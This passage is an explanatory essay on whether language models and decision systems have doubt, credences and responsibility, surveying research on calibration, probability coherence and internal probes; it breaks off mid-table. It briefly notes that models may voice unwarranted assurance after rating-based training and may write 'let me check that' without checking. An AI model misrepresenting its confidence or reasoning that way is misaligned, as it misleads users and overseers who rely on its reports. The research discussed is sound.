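# Whether current AI systems can doubt, mean anything, or be responsible for decisions

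## The claim, and how the systems it concerns work

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and writes by sampling from them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models. A decision model outputs a score or a class, such as a credit score or a patient's risk of infection, that someone then acts on. People now use both kinds of system for judgements they once got mostly from other people, such as a possible diagnosis, a summary of a legal argument or a view on whether a borrower will repay. When a person gives such a judgement, others can ask whether she doubts it, what she means by it and whether she will take responsibility for it. A common view is that these questions do not apply to an AI system, because it has no doubts, means nothing and is responsible for nothing.

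### Three claims that usually come as one

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) state the view in full in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from perception to the weighing of values, and argue that a large language model (LLM) has only a statistical stand-in for each. On doubt, they write that "LLMs lack metacognition entirely". Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive states and using the result to control behaviour. On their account, when a model outputs "I'm not sure", no internal confidence signal lies behind the phrase. On meaning, they hold that models track which words go together, so what stabilises in the output is "a distribution, not a meaning". On responsibility, they argue that a human judgement is a commitment with consequences for the person who makes it, whereas a model's errors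 "carry no internal repercussions".

These are separate claims, so someone could accept one and reject another. A four-year-old has doubts and means what she says, but no court would hold her to a contract. A company can owe damages even though nobody thinks it feels anything.

The questions of doubt, meaning and responsibility call for different evidence. Experiments can test whether a network contains a signal of its own uncertainty. Whether its words mean anything depends on what gives any word meaning, which philosophers dispute. Responsibility depends partly on how people choose to arrange their institutions. In an essay for The Atlantic quoted by MIT News, MIT professor Deb Roy argues that social sanction, legal penalty and loss of reputation all presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say". Roy finds no such agent in a language model. This argument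 concerns only responsibility, and it would be no weaker if models tracked their own uncertainty perfectly.

The question matters in practice because people act on confident outputs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a mock-trial study in which jurors rated more confident witnesses as more credible and more expert, and later work in which people began to discount misplaced confidence only with experience. A chatbot's confident tone can persuade readers in the same way, whether or not anything in the network supports it. If nothing does, the tone is worthless as a guide and readers need outside checks. Otherwise, engineers could try to make that support visible.

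Someone must also answer for the consequences of a decision. Open Forum's *Why deep mind can't think* (2026), a popular version of the denial, warns that when people treat fluent output as authoritative, responsibility shifts away from human decision makers and errors are blamed on the machine. The denial is meant to prevent this, because if the machine cannot be responsible, a person has to be.

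Some US physicians and federal judges already use AI in work that involves consequential decisions. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 17% of US physicians reported using AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% includes awareness as well as use. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 61.6% of the federal judges who replied to a survey in late 2025 used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4% used one daily. Only 112 of the 502 judges in the sample replied, so the share among all judges could be quite different.

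In both professions a human still signs the result, and the public seems to want that. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026). Respondents were generally open to AI in medical and administrative tasks but showed little support for AI without human oversight. Fewer respondents were willing to accept AI for deciding insurance claims than for any other task in the survey.

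### How a language model produces an answer

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how a language model processes text. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and gives each an identifying number. An embedding layer maps each number to a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space of many dimensions. Tokens that occur in similar contexts get nearby points. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, which together form a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. Each block recomputes every token's vector using the surrounding text, so "bank" ends up with one vector after "river" and another after "savings". These intermediate vectors are the model's activations.

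From the output of the last block, a final layer computes one number for each token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and a higher logit marks a more likely continuation. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For a token i with logit z_i,

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Suppose that a question leaves only two live options, "Yes" with a logit of 2 and "No" with a logit of 1.

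| Temperature | Logits divided by temperature | Exponentials | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 and 2 | 54.60 and 7.39 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 7.39 and 2.72 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 1 and 0.5 | 2.72 and 1.65 | 62% | 38% |

The software then picks a token at random according to these weights, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. In Keeling and Street's example, the question is who directed *Fight Club*. The first draw might give "David", and the next, with "David" now part of the input, might give "Fincher".

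"Yes" is the more likely answer at every temperature, and as T approaches zero, the probability of choosing it approaches 1. A user who asked the same question a hundred times would get "No" about 12 times at temperature 0.5, 27 times at 1 and 38 times at 2, although the network computed the same logits every time. How much a chatbot seems to waver therefore depends partly on the temperature setting, which has nothing to do with the evidence.

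A second reason for caution about reading these percentages as doubt is that they are probabilities of tokens. An answer to the *Fight Club* question could begin with "The", "It" or "Fincher", so a model could give each of several openings a low probability even though they all lead to the same director. Keeling and Street point out that researchers nonetheless attribute to models confidence in propositions of every kind, not only those about which token comes next. A separate argument is needed to establish whether a model has credences, or degrees of belief in propositions.

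Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude much more from the same mechanism. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph whose nodes are tokens and whose edges carry transition probabilities, and they infer that the process has no place for truth, reference or uncertainty. The description fits the output loop, but the inference is weaker. At each step, a large computation over all the preceding text produces new probabilities, and the graph description leaves out what that computation represents. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that humans can refrain from judging while a model must predict. A model must output some token, but that token can be the first of "I don't know", so the model can produce text without committing to an answer. They would presumably reply that no uncertainty lies behind such phrases, but that is a claim about the inside of the network, which researchers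 can check.

### What post-training and written-out reasoning add

In the first stage of training, the network predicts each next token in a vast amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (hundreds of billions of them, in Keeling and Street's account) to reduce the error. The resulting model is good at continuing documents. Developers then apply post-training, which shapes how the model answers. In one common method, people rate answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make highly rated answers more probable. In another, a program checks each answer, for instance by running the model's code or comparing its final number with a known solution, and the training rewards answers that pass.

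After training with either method, the network still computes logits. Post-training changes which tokens get high ones, including the tokens that make up a hedge or an assurance. If raters prefer assured answers, assured wording becomes more probable even where accuracy stays the same, which is a good reason not to judge a chatbot's accuracy by its tone. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and say that training on human ratings makes a model behave as if it had preferences without creating any internal states that resemble them. The training method alone cannot settle that, because the parameter changes that alter the model's behavior also alter its activations.

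Writing out its reasoning can change a model's answer. Keeling and Street cite a 2022 finding by Jason Wei and colleagues that models did substantially better at arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. Developers have since trained models to write out such reasoning before they answer. The mechanism is the same loop as before, in which each written step joins the input and every later token depends on it. A model can therefore write a provisional answer, check it, and end with a different one.

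This bears on the assertion by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that a generative system has no internal place where claims can be tested or withdrawn. Such systems do withdraw claims, at least in the text they produce. But the written steps may not fully match the computation that produces the answer, so a system could write "let me check that" without checking anything, just as it could write "I'm sure" without being sure.

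### Scores, thresholds and agents

A decision model usually has a narrower job. For example, a hospital model might estimate a patient's risk of a dangerous infection from inputs, or features, such as temperature, heart rate, age and a few blood values. In the simplest design, the model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 with the two-option form of softmax, so that a total of −2.44 becomes a risk of 8%. The developer finds the weights by fitting the model to data from past patients whose outcomes are known. More complex designs replace the weighted sum with hundreds of decision trees or a neural network, but they still output a score.

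An 8% risk is not yet a decision. The hospital has to choose a threshold above which the score sets off an alarm, and the choice depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed infection and p the risk. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM, so the alarm is worth raising when

p > F / (F + M).

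If a missed infection is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm threshold is 10%, and a patient with an estimated risk of 8% gets no alarm. If it is nineteen times as bad, the threshold is 5%, and the same patient gets one. The model is the same in both cases. The person who judged how bad a missed infection is, or the hospital that employs them, is an obvious candidate for having made the decision. The hospital could also set two thresholds and send every patient between them to a doctor.

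An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model outputs text in an agreed format that names a tool, such as a web search, a database or a payment system, and gives the details of the request. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or a limit stops it. An agent that handles refunds might look up an order, compare it with the shop's policy and issue the money without involving an employee. Its output is a decision because somebody gave the program permission to pay. Unlike the hospital's alarm, such an agent may have no explicit threshold unless its builders wrote one in.

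### Reading and changing activations

Much of the dispute about doubt and meaning concerns what happens inside a network, and researchers have two main tools for studying this. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. To look for a signal of uncertainty, researchers could run a model on thousands of questions, record the activations just before each answer, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. They then test the probe on new questions. If it predicts errors well, the activations carry information about how likely the model is to be right.

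Success with a probe is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the probe might have picked up something that merely correlates with error, such as an obscure topic or a long question. The activations can also contain information that has no effect on the model's output.

Researchers test for that difference with steering. They compute a direction in activation space, often by subtracting the average activations on one set of inputs from the average on another, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. If adding an "uncertain" direction makes the model hedge or decline to answer, and subtracting it makes the model commit to an answer, then whatever the direction encodes helps cause the behaviour. A large enough multiple can put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, and a change in behaviour there may be poor evidence of how the model normally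 works. When a probe and a steering test agree, and the multiple is modest, the two together are much stronger evidence than either alone.

### Two readings of a mental word

Even a perfect set of such experiments would leave the word "doubt" ambiguous. A doctor who doubts her diagnosis because the evidence is thin is less ready to commit to it, orders another test and perhaps asks a colleague. She may also feel uneasy. On the functional reading, "doubt" means the state that arises from weak evidence and changes what happens next. On the phenomenal reading, it means what it is like for her to be in that state.

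Some denials plainly concern phenomenal experience. The text that National Herald published as *A valuable tool that requires vigilance* holds that artificial intelligences have no experiences, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know "from within" what love or responsibility mean. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are mostly making functional claims when they deny that models monitor their errors or can suspend judgement, and other researchers dispute those claims. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, grants that models are not yet capable of robust metacognition, which is a weaker claim than that they lack it entirely. It also reports that training and prompting can improve models' metacognitive skills, and holds that metacognition can operate functionally in such systems.

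Most of the available evidence bears on the functional reading, since experiments measure outputs, activations and the effects of changing them. If a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy exactly, and the match came from an internal signal, that would count heavily against Quattrociocchi and colleagues but have no bearing on the National Herald text.

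## What doubt is, and whether a model has degrees of belief

A person who doubts a claim has considered it, thinks it may be false and has not settled the matter. Doubt is easy to confuse with other states. Someone who has never heard of the Riemann hypothesis is ignorant of it and so cannot doubt it. A die lands unpredictably but has no view about how it will land. A colleague who begins every email with "I may be wrong, but" may be sure of herself and merely polite. Someone who suspends judgement takes neither side, whereas a doctor can doubt her diagnosis and still hold it.

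### Deliberate doubt, real doubt and open questions

In the *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes doubted on purpose, to find beliefs that could survive doubt. He resolved to withhold belief from anything he could find a reason to doubt, and he found reasons almost everywhere. The senses sometimes deceive, dreams can seem real, and a powerful demon might be misleading him even about arithmetic. He did not think the demon likely. Because his doubt was a method, he could go through it without changing how he lived.

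The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce objected in 1868 that nobody can start from doubts like these, because real doubt needs a positive reason. In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877) he described doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and he called this struggle inquiry. Turning a sentence into a question does not start that struggle. A chatbot asked to list the ways its answer might be wrong can imitate Descartes's exercise fairly well, but the list alone would not show doubt in Peirce's sense.

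In papers from 2013 and 2017, the philosopher Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgement is more than lacking a belief, since people lack beliefs about countless questions that never occurred to them. She thinks it is an attitude towards a question, which people have when they treat the question as open and inquire into it. Critics reply that a person can suspend judgement about whether the number of stars is even without intending to find out. If Friedman is right, a system that outputs "I don't know" and does nothing further has not suspended judgement, though one that then searches for the answer might have.

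### Five conditions

These accounts suggest five conditions, and a state can meet some of them without the rest:

1. Uncertainty about a proposition: the doubter has a credence in some claim, and it falls short of certainty.
2. A representation that one may be wrong: she registers that her own judgement could be mistaken, which is a fact about her as well as about the world.
3. An effect on action: because of the doubt she checks, waits, asks someone or declines to commit.
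4. Revision for reasons: relevant evidence changes her credence and irrelevant remarks do not.
5. Felt unease: there is something it is like for her to be unsure.

Descartes's exercise mostly lacks the effect on action and the unease. Everyday doubt usually has all five features, as a comparison between a hesitant doctor and three artificial cases shows.

| Case | Uncertainty about a proposition | Represents that it may be wrong | Effect on action | Revision for reasons | Felt unease |
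|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: 70% chance of rain | Yes, as a number | Only if it also gives the spread between model runs | In its readers | Yes, when new measurements arrive | No |
| Loan classifier: 0.51 | Yes, as a number | No | Only if the lender sends close cases to a person | Only through new inputs or retraining | No |
| Chatbot: "I may be mistaken" | Unclear | In words | None if the answer stays the same | Unclear: it may simply give way to the user | Unknown |
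| Hesitant doctor | Yes | Yes | Orders another test | Yes, when the result comes back | Usually |

The "yes, as a number" entries are generous. A forecast or a score is a probability for a proposition, but sceptics dispute whether it is anyone's degree of belief.

The classifier's 0.51 also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose the score is the share of similar past applicants who repaid. It would be 0.51 whether 51 of 100 applicants repaid or 5,100 of 10,000, but the standard error would be about 5 percentage points in the first case and half a point in the second. Ten further defaults would lower the first estimate to 46% and leave the second at 51%.

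Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from chance in the events themselves, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the observer's lack of knowledge, and evidence can reduce it. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half and has no doubts about the coin. A single probability therefore cannot show that a system represents its own fallibility. It can at most show uncertainty about a proposition, and even that is disputed for language models.

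### Whether models have credences at all

Keeling and Street separate three questions that researchers tend to treat as one: what people mean when they attribute confidence to a language model, whether models have any confidence, and whether the usual measurements detect it.

There are two traditional views of what a credence is. Mentalists hold that it is a real mental state that, together with what the agent wants, causes behaviour. Behaviourists treat it as a construct that an observer derives from the agent's choices. Their view rests on a theorem Leonard Savage proved, which shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, such as transitivity, an observer can represent her as maximising expected utility relative to exactly one credence function. The theorem does not require that function to exist in her head.

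Keeling and Street argue that when researchers attribute degrees of belief to a model, they mean it literally and in the mentalist sense. These attributions cannot be shorthand for token probabilities, because they cover far more than the next token. Researchers also want more than to extract useful, well-calibrated numbers. Many say they want honest models, and they worry that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if they think the model has a confidence of its own, which the number could misreport.

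Keeling and Street think it is plausible but unproven that models have credences. They set aside what models write about their own confidence, because training on human text would produce such sentences whether or not models had credences. They put more hope in an inference to the best explanation. A model can navigate a simulated space through text commands and then describe the layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this ability, but statistical patterns in language might explain it too. Probes can also use a model's activations to predict better than chance whether a statement is true. But a probe would succeed equally well on a system that had desires, if those desires happened to correlate with the truth. And even if a model tags statements as true in a belief-like way, the tag need not come in degrees.

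### Four objections to the measurements

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways. They ask the model to state its confidence as a number, ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer, or read the probability it assigns to a token such as "Yes". Keeling and Street raise objections to all three methods and try to answer most of those objections.

The first objection is that chance affects a model's answers. When a model answers "75%", the software has drawn that answer from several the model could have given, so one report cannot simply be the credence. Keeling and Street reply that many reports together might reveal it. If a model gives numbers between 93% and 97% in nearly all of a hundred trials, it may have a credence near 95%, much as a person's answers to the same question vary a little from day to day around a stable belief.

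But the spread of those answers depends on the temperature, as the "Yes" and "No" example showed, and a setting chosen by the user can hardly be part of what the model believes. They reply that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is special because it gives the probabilities that training fitted to text. I find this convincing for a model that has only been trained to predict text.

 Post-training then shifts those probabilities, so for a finished chatbot the special status of that temperature is less clear.

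The sampling method raises the same difficulty. Under top-p sampling, the software draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p near 0, almost any model gives the same answer every time and looks certain. Keeling and Street propose setting p to 1, which keeps every token in the draw at the probability the network gave it. They admit that removing these distortions is not enough, because nobody has explained why the spread of a model's answers should reflect its credences at all.

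Their last objection concerns the gap between tokens and propositions. Suppose a model answers "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" with these probabilities: 50% for "Yes", 10% for "Sure" and other affirmatives, 15% for "No" and its equivalents, 12% for "Probably" and 13% for everything else. Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning such numbers into a credence:

- Taking the probability of "Yes" alone gives 50%, but ignores other words that mean the same.
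- Adding up all the affirmatives gives 60%, but the total for yes and no then falls short of 100%, because some probability goes to other words.
- Dividing the affirmatives by the affirmatives and denials together gives 60/75, or 80%.

The 80% figure seems best, but the rule that produces it ignores "Probably", which expresses an attitude to the claim just as "Yes" does. Nobody knows how to combine a 12% chance of writing "Probably" with a 50% chance of writing "Yes". The numbers can also change if the question is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", although the proposition is the same. Keeling and Street offer no solution to these problems. Their objections count heavily against treating any one number as the model's credence, but less against a method that looks for something common to many different outputs.

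### What a belief would have to do

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe what such a common element would have to be like. They first reject a popular argument that a system trained only to predict text cannot know anything. The argument infers how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people still track the truth about many things because doing so helps. A text predictor might track the truth for a similar reason.

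Economists often measure a person's credences by offering her bets or by paying her according to the accuracy of her forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for a model, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. They would rather look inside the network, since researchers have access to a model's internals that they lack with people. They count a representation there as belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards.

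Accuracy requires an internal representation of belief to be mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Accuracy alone can easily mislead. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false statements with high accuracy, but their statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, evidently because the probes had picked up something other than truth.

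Coherence requires the representation to follow the rules of logic and probability, and to stay the same when a sentence's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. A method for reading the model's belief in each of two claims must also work for the claim that both are true. Coherence is not enough either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could pass many of the same tests as a representation of what is true.

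Uniformity requires one method of reading the representation to work across subjects, from cities to numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction in activation space corresponding to truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. The use requirement is that the model relies on the representation when it produces text. For example, if researchers push a representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain.

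All four standards come in degrees. Coherence is the easiest to test from outside, because a tester only has to compare the model's answers with each other and needs no record of what happened.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

In January 2024 Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models on 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. They asked separately for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. Probability theory ties these together. For example,

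P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The models' answers often broke such identities, and in the same way people's answers do. Sums with more positive than negative terms came out too high. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

One explanation that Zhu and Griffiths discuss, the Bayesian Sampler, shows how coherent estimates could lie behind incoherent answers. It supposes that a person mentally draws N samples of an event and mixes the result with a prior that favours the middle of the scale. If θ is her underlying estimate and β the strength of the prior, her average answer is

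(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

If N is 8 and β is 1, an underlying estimate of θ produces an average answer of 0.8θ + 0.1. Underlying estimates of 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B without A and 0.5 for A or B are coherent, because the first two add up to the third. But the answers will average 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the identity (the first two minus the third) comes to 0.10 instead of 0. A rival model, which adds random noise to the samples, predicts much the same pattern, and the language models' answers did not show which model was right.

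Another test is whether a model's credences change coherently as it reads new evidence. Suppose a model gives a hypothesis a credence of 20%, then reads evidence that is four times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 4:4, so the credence should rise to 50%. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger pre-trained models came closer to the updates the theorem requires, with a correlation of 0.906 between their score and the logarithm of their size, but that all the models moved too little. In the example above, a model that moved half as far as it should in log-odds would reach only 33%.

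In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science, trivia and arithmetic questions with passages that were helpful, irrelevant, misleading or right only by luck. Helpful passages raised confidence, as they should. On science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence rose from 92.5% to 98.6%, and its accuracy rose from 73% to 91.5%. But a passage taken from an unrelated question, which should have made no difference, lowered its confidence to 86.1%.

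When GPT-3.5 was given misleading worked solutions to arithmetic problems, its confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. This is weaker evidence of a gross failure to revise for reasons than it seems, because Kim and colleagues averaged the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. A model could have wrongly treated the misleading solution as reliable, changed its answer and expressed more confidence in the new one without violating Bayes' theorem.

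*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how models updated their estimates of hidden facts, such as an opponent's type of strategy, with the updates Bayes' theorem prescribes. In early rounds, the models' internal estimates followed the theorem much more closely than their stated estimates did, so a poor verbal report can understate the information in the network. Updating then got worse as play went on.

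### Newer models and stricter tests

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures the incoherence of a model's probabilities by the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from them. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities used as prices are incoherent. In one example, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's return would fall between −1 and 0 on a standardised scale, 38.33% that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 81.67% that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 78.33%. Someone who bought a third of a unit of each narrow bet and sold a third of a unit of the wide one would gain about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, wherever the return fell.

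Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately. Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions to GPT-OSS-120B and found that irrelevant remarks could raise its incoherence tenfold. One remark that raised it was that the user's phone battery was at 70%. If such a remark pulls every estimate towards 70%, the probabilities given for an event and its opposite will add up to more than 100%.

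Random sampling explains little of this incoherence, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical across five attempts. The incoherence appeared when the model answered each question in a separate session with no memory of the others, and asking about all 14 events in one query removed nearly all of it. All these forecasts concerned stock returns, and the experiments with different prompts used only one model, so the effects may differ in size for other subjects or models.

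Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, posed a harder problem to seven recent models, in which they had to infer a hidden fact from records. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the Vigoum Gazette may be a careful source or a careless one. The correct probabilities are 25.8% that the Gazette is careful, 11.4% that the plant will close if it is, and 37.4% if it is not. The law of total probability then fixes the overall chance of closure:

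0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate session and compared each model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The gap averaged only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

He also asked some questions in three wordings, which distinguishes unstable answers from inconsistent judgement. GLM 5.3's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging across wordings would remove much of the gap. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had persistent gaps, typically equivalent to 7 to 9 percentage points around an even chance. Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be too high relative to their other answers, and Gemini's too low. This is evidence against Zhu and Griffiths's suggestion that human-like deviations are inherent in models that generate text token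 by token. The estimates of persistence come from only 83 repeated comparisons per model, and their margins of error are wide.

### One number behind many answers

A model might give consistent probabilities and still act in ways unrelated to them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for this by treating each output as an imperfect measurement of one hidden degree of belief. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case they collected 16 outputs, including a stated probability, verbal ratings and yes-or-no decisions.

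Smolin and Wilder made some of the decisions equivalent. A model might learn that it should act above a probability of one third, that a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, or that a bet wins two points or loses one. Anyone who maximises expected value should act above a credence of one third in all three decisions. They inferred one number per case from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others.

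For the most capable models, the prediction ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the same choice was presented as a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

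These results partly answer Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt about betting. The model doesn't have to want the winnings, as long as it follows the instructions about payoffs and its choices are consistent with its other answers. The results also suggest a reply to the objection that any single number depends on chance and wording, since no single output has to be the credence.

Smolin and Wilder also had two models write out reasoning about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each version. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences in the written reasoning. A credence may therefore belong less to a model alone than to a model together with the text in its context. If so, some of the incoherence found in tests that put every question in a separate session may be disagreement between sessions that had reasoned differently.

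A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that models believe anything, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. The loan classifier shows why, since a lender could apply a dozen thresholds to its score and the score would perfectly predict every resulting decision. On a behaviourist view, then, the most capable models have credences about the kinds of question in these tests, but in that sense the loan classifier has credences too. The mentalist claim requires an internal state that causes the answers. The evidence for such a state is still indirect, but it is better than it was when Keeling and Street wrote, because a shared internal estimate is a simple explanation of why such different outputs agree.

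### Whether human incoherence matters

People also break the rules of probability, which considerably weakens the objection that models have no degrees of belief because their probabilities are incoherent. By that reasoning, the people in the studies that Zhu and Griffiths cite would have none either. Herrmann and Levinstein sensibly conclude that people are coherent enough for talk of their beliefs to be useful, and that we should hold models to the same standard. The phone battery example has a human parallel too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974 that a number from a rigged wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates of unrelated quantities.

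The comparison with people may even be unfair to the models, since a person answering a second question can usually remember her answer to the first. But the comparison only removes a reason for denying that models have credences. A model trained on human text could reproduce human errors without sharing the states that cause them in people. The size of the errors also matters, because a model whose answers would let a bettor win a fifth of every stake is unlikely to have settled estimates, regardless of how people perform.

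### Felt doubt

None of these tests measures the unease that Peirce described. Keeling and Street point out that someone can hold that software could have credences, because credences are computational states, and still deny that software has any experiences. On that view, a model could meet the first four conditions but not the fifth.

Whether a model feels anything depends on what consciousness requires, and researchers disagree about that. Some theories tie experience to how a system processes information, so a program could have it. Others require a living body or particular features of brains, which would rule out current models however they behaved. A chatbot's statement that it feels unsure cannot settle which theory is right, because its training text is full of people saying the same thing.

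## How closely stated confidence matches accuracy

A forecaster's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be badly wrong. If she lives in a desert and gives rain a 90% chance every day and no rain a 10% chance, her probabilities add up to 100%, but it rains on far fewer than 90% of days. Researchers need a record of which answers were right to find out whether confidence matches accuracy.

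### Calibration, scoring rules and discrimination

Suppose a model gives N answers. Let c_i be its stated confidence in answer i, and let y_i be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives at 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far it falls short. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weight each gap by n_b, the number of answers in the bin:

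ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The result depends somewhat on how many bins they choose. The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she believes. If she believes an answer has probability p of being right and states c, her expected score is

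p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when c = p. With a belief of 70%, she can expect 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%. Not every plausible rule has this property. If the score were the plain distance between c and y, she could expect 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating.

Discrimination is a separate matter: is confidence higher on right answers than on wrong ones? The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

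AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and a value of 1 means perfect separation. For example, three models might each answer ten questions and get six right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the right answers, 10% on the wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |

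In the top row, each of the six right answers adds a penalty of 0.1² and each of the four wrong ones adds 0.9². The total is 3.30, or 0.33 per answer.

Calibration alone does not show that a system can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. The model that always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help a user find its four mistakes. The model that gives either 90% or 10% is slightly miscalibrated, yet the user could find all four mistakes by checking only its 10% answers.

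The Brier score mixes the two properties. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that, for answers grouped by stated confidence,

Brier = miscalibration − resolution + a(1 − a),

where a is overall accuracy, miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and a. For the three models this gives 0.09 − 0 + 0.24, then 0 − 0 + 0.24, then 0.01 − 0.24 + 0.24. The last term, a(1 − a), is what a model would score by stating its own average accuracy every time. It makes a useful yardstick, because a model has to tell its answers apart to beat it.

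### Fifteen models and one person

In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues scored the stated confidence of 15 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, which the first author wrote by hand and kept private so that no model could have trained on them. There were 50 questions in each of four categories:

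- Spatial reasoning: someone puts a marble into a mug with a hole in the bottom and flips the mug upside down onto a table. Where is the marble?
- High-precision mathematics: take the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456 and round to the nearest integer. (The answer is 85.)
- Word lookup: which word comes fifth in the seventh chapter of the second Harry Potter novel?
- Unknowable questions: what colour was a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026?

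The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence level, given as a whole number from 0 to 100, with 25 meaning a random guess. The baseline was a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, the expected score for guessing every time with 25% confidence. Each model answered all the questions three times. One volunteer also answered them, with internet access and exactly one minute per question.

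The last column below adds the yardstick a(1 − a), worked out from each accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Score for always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
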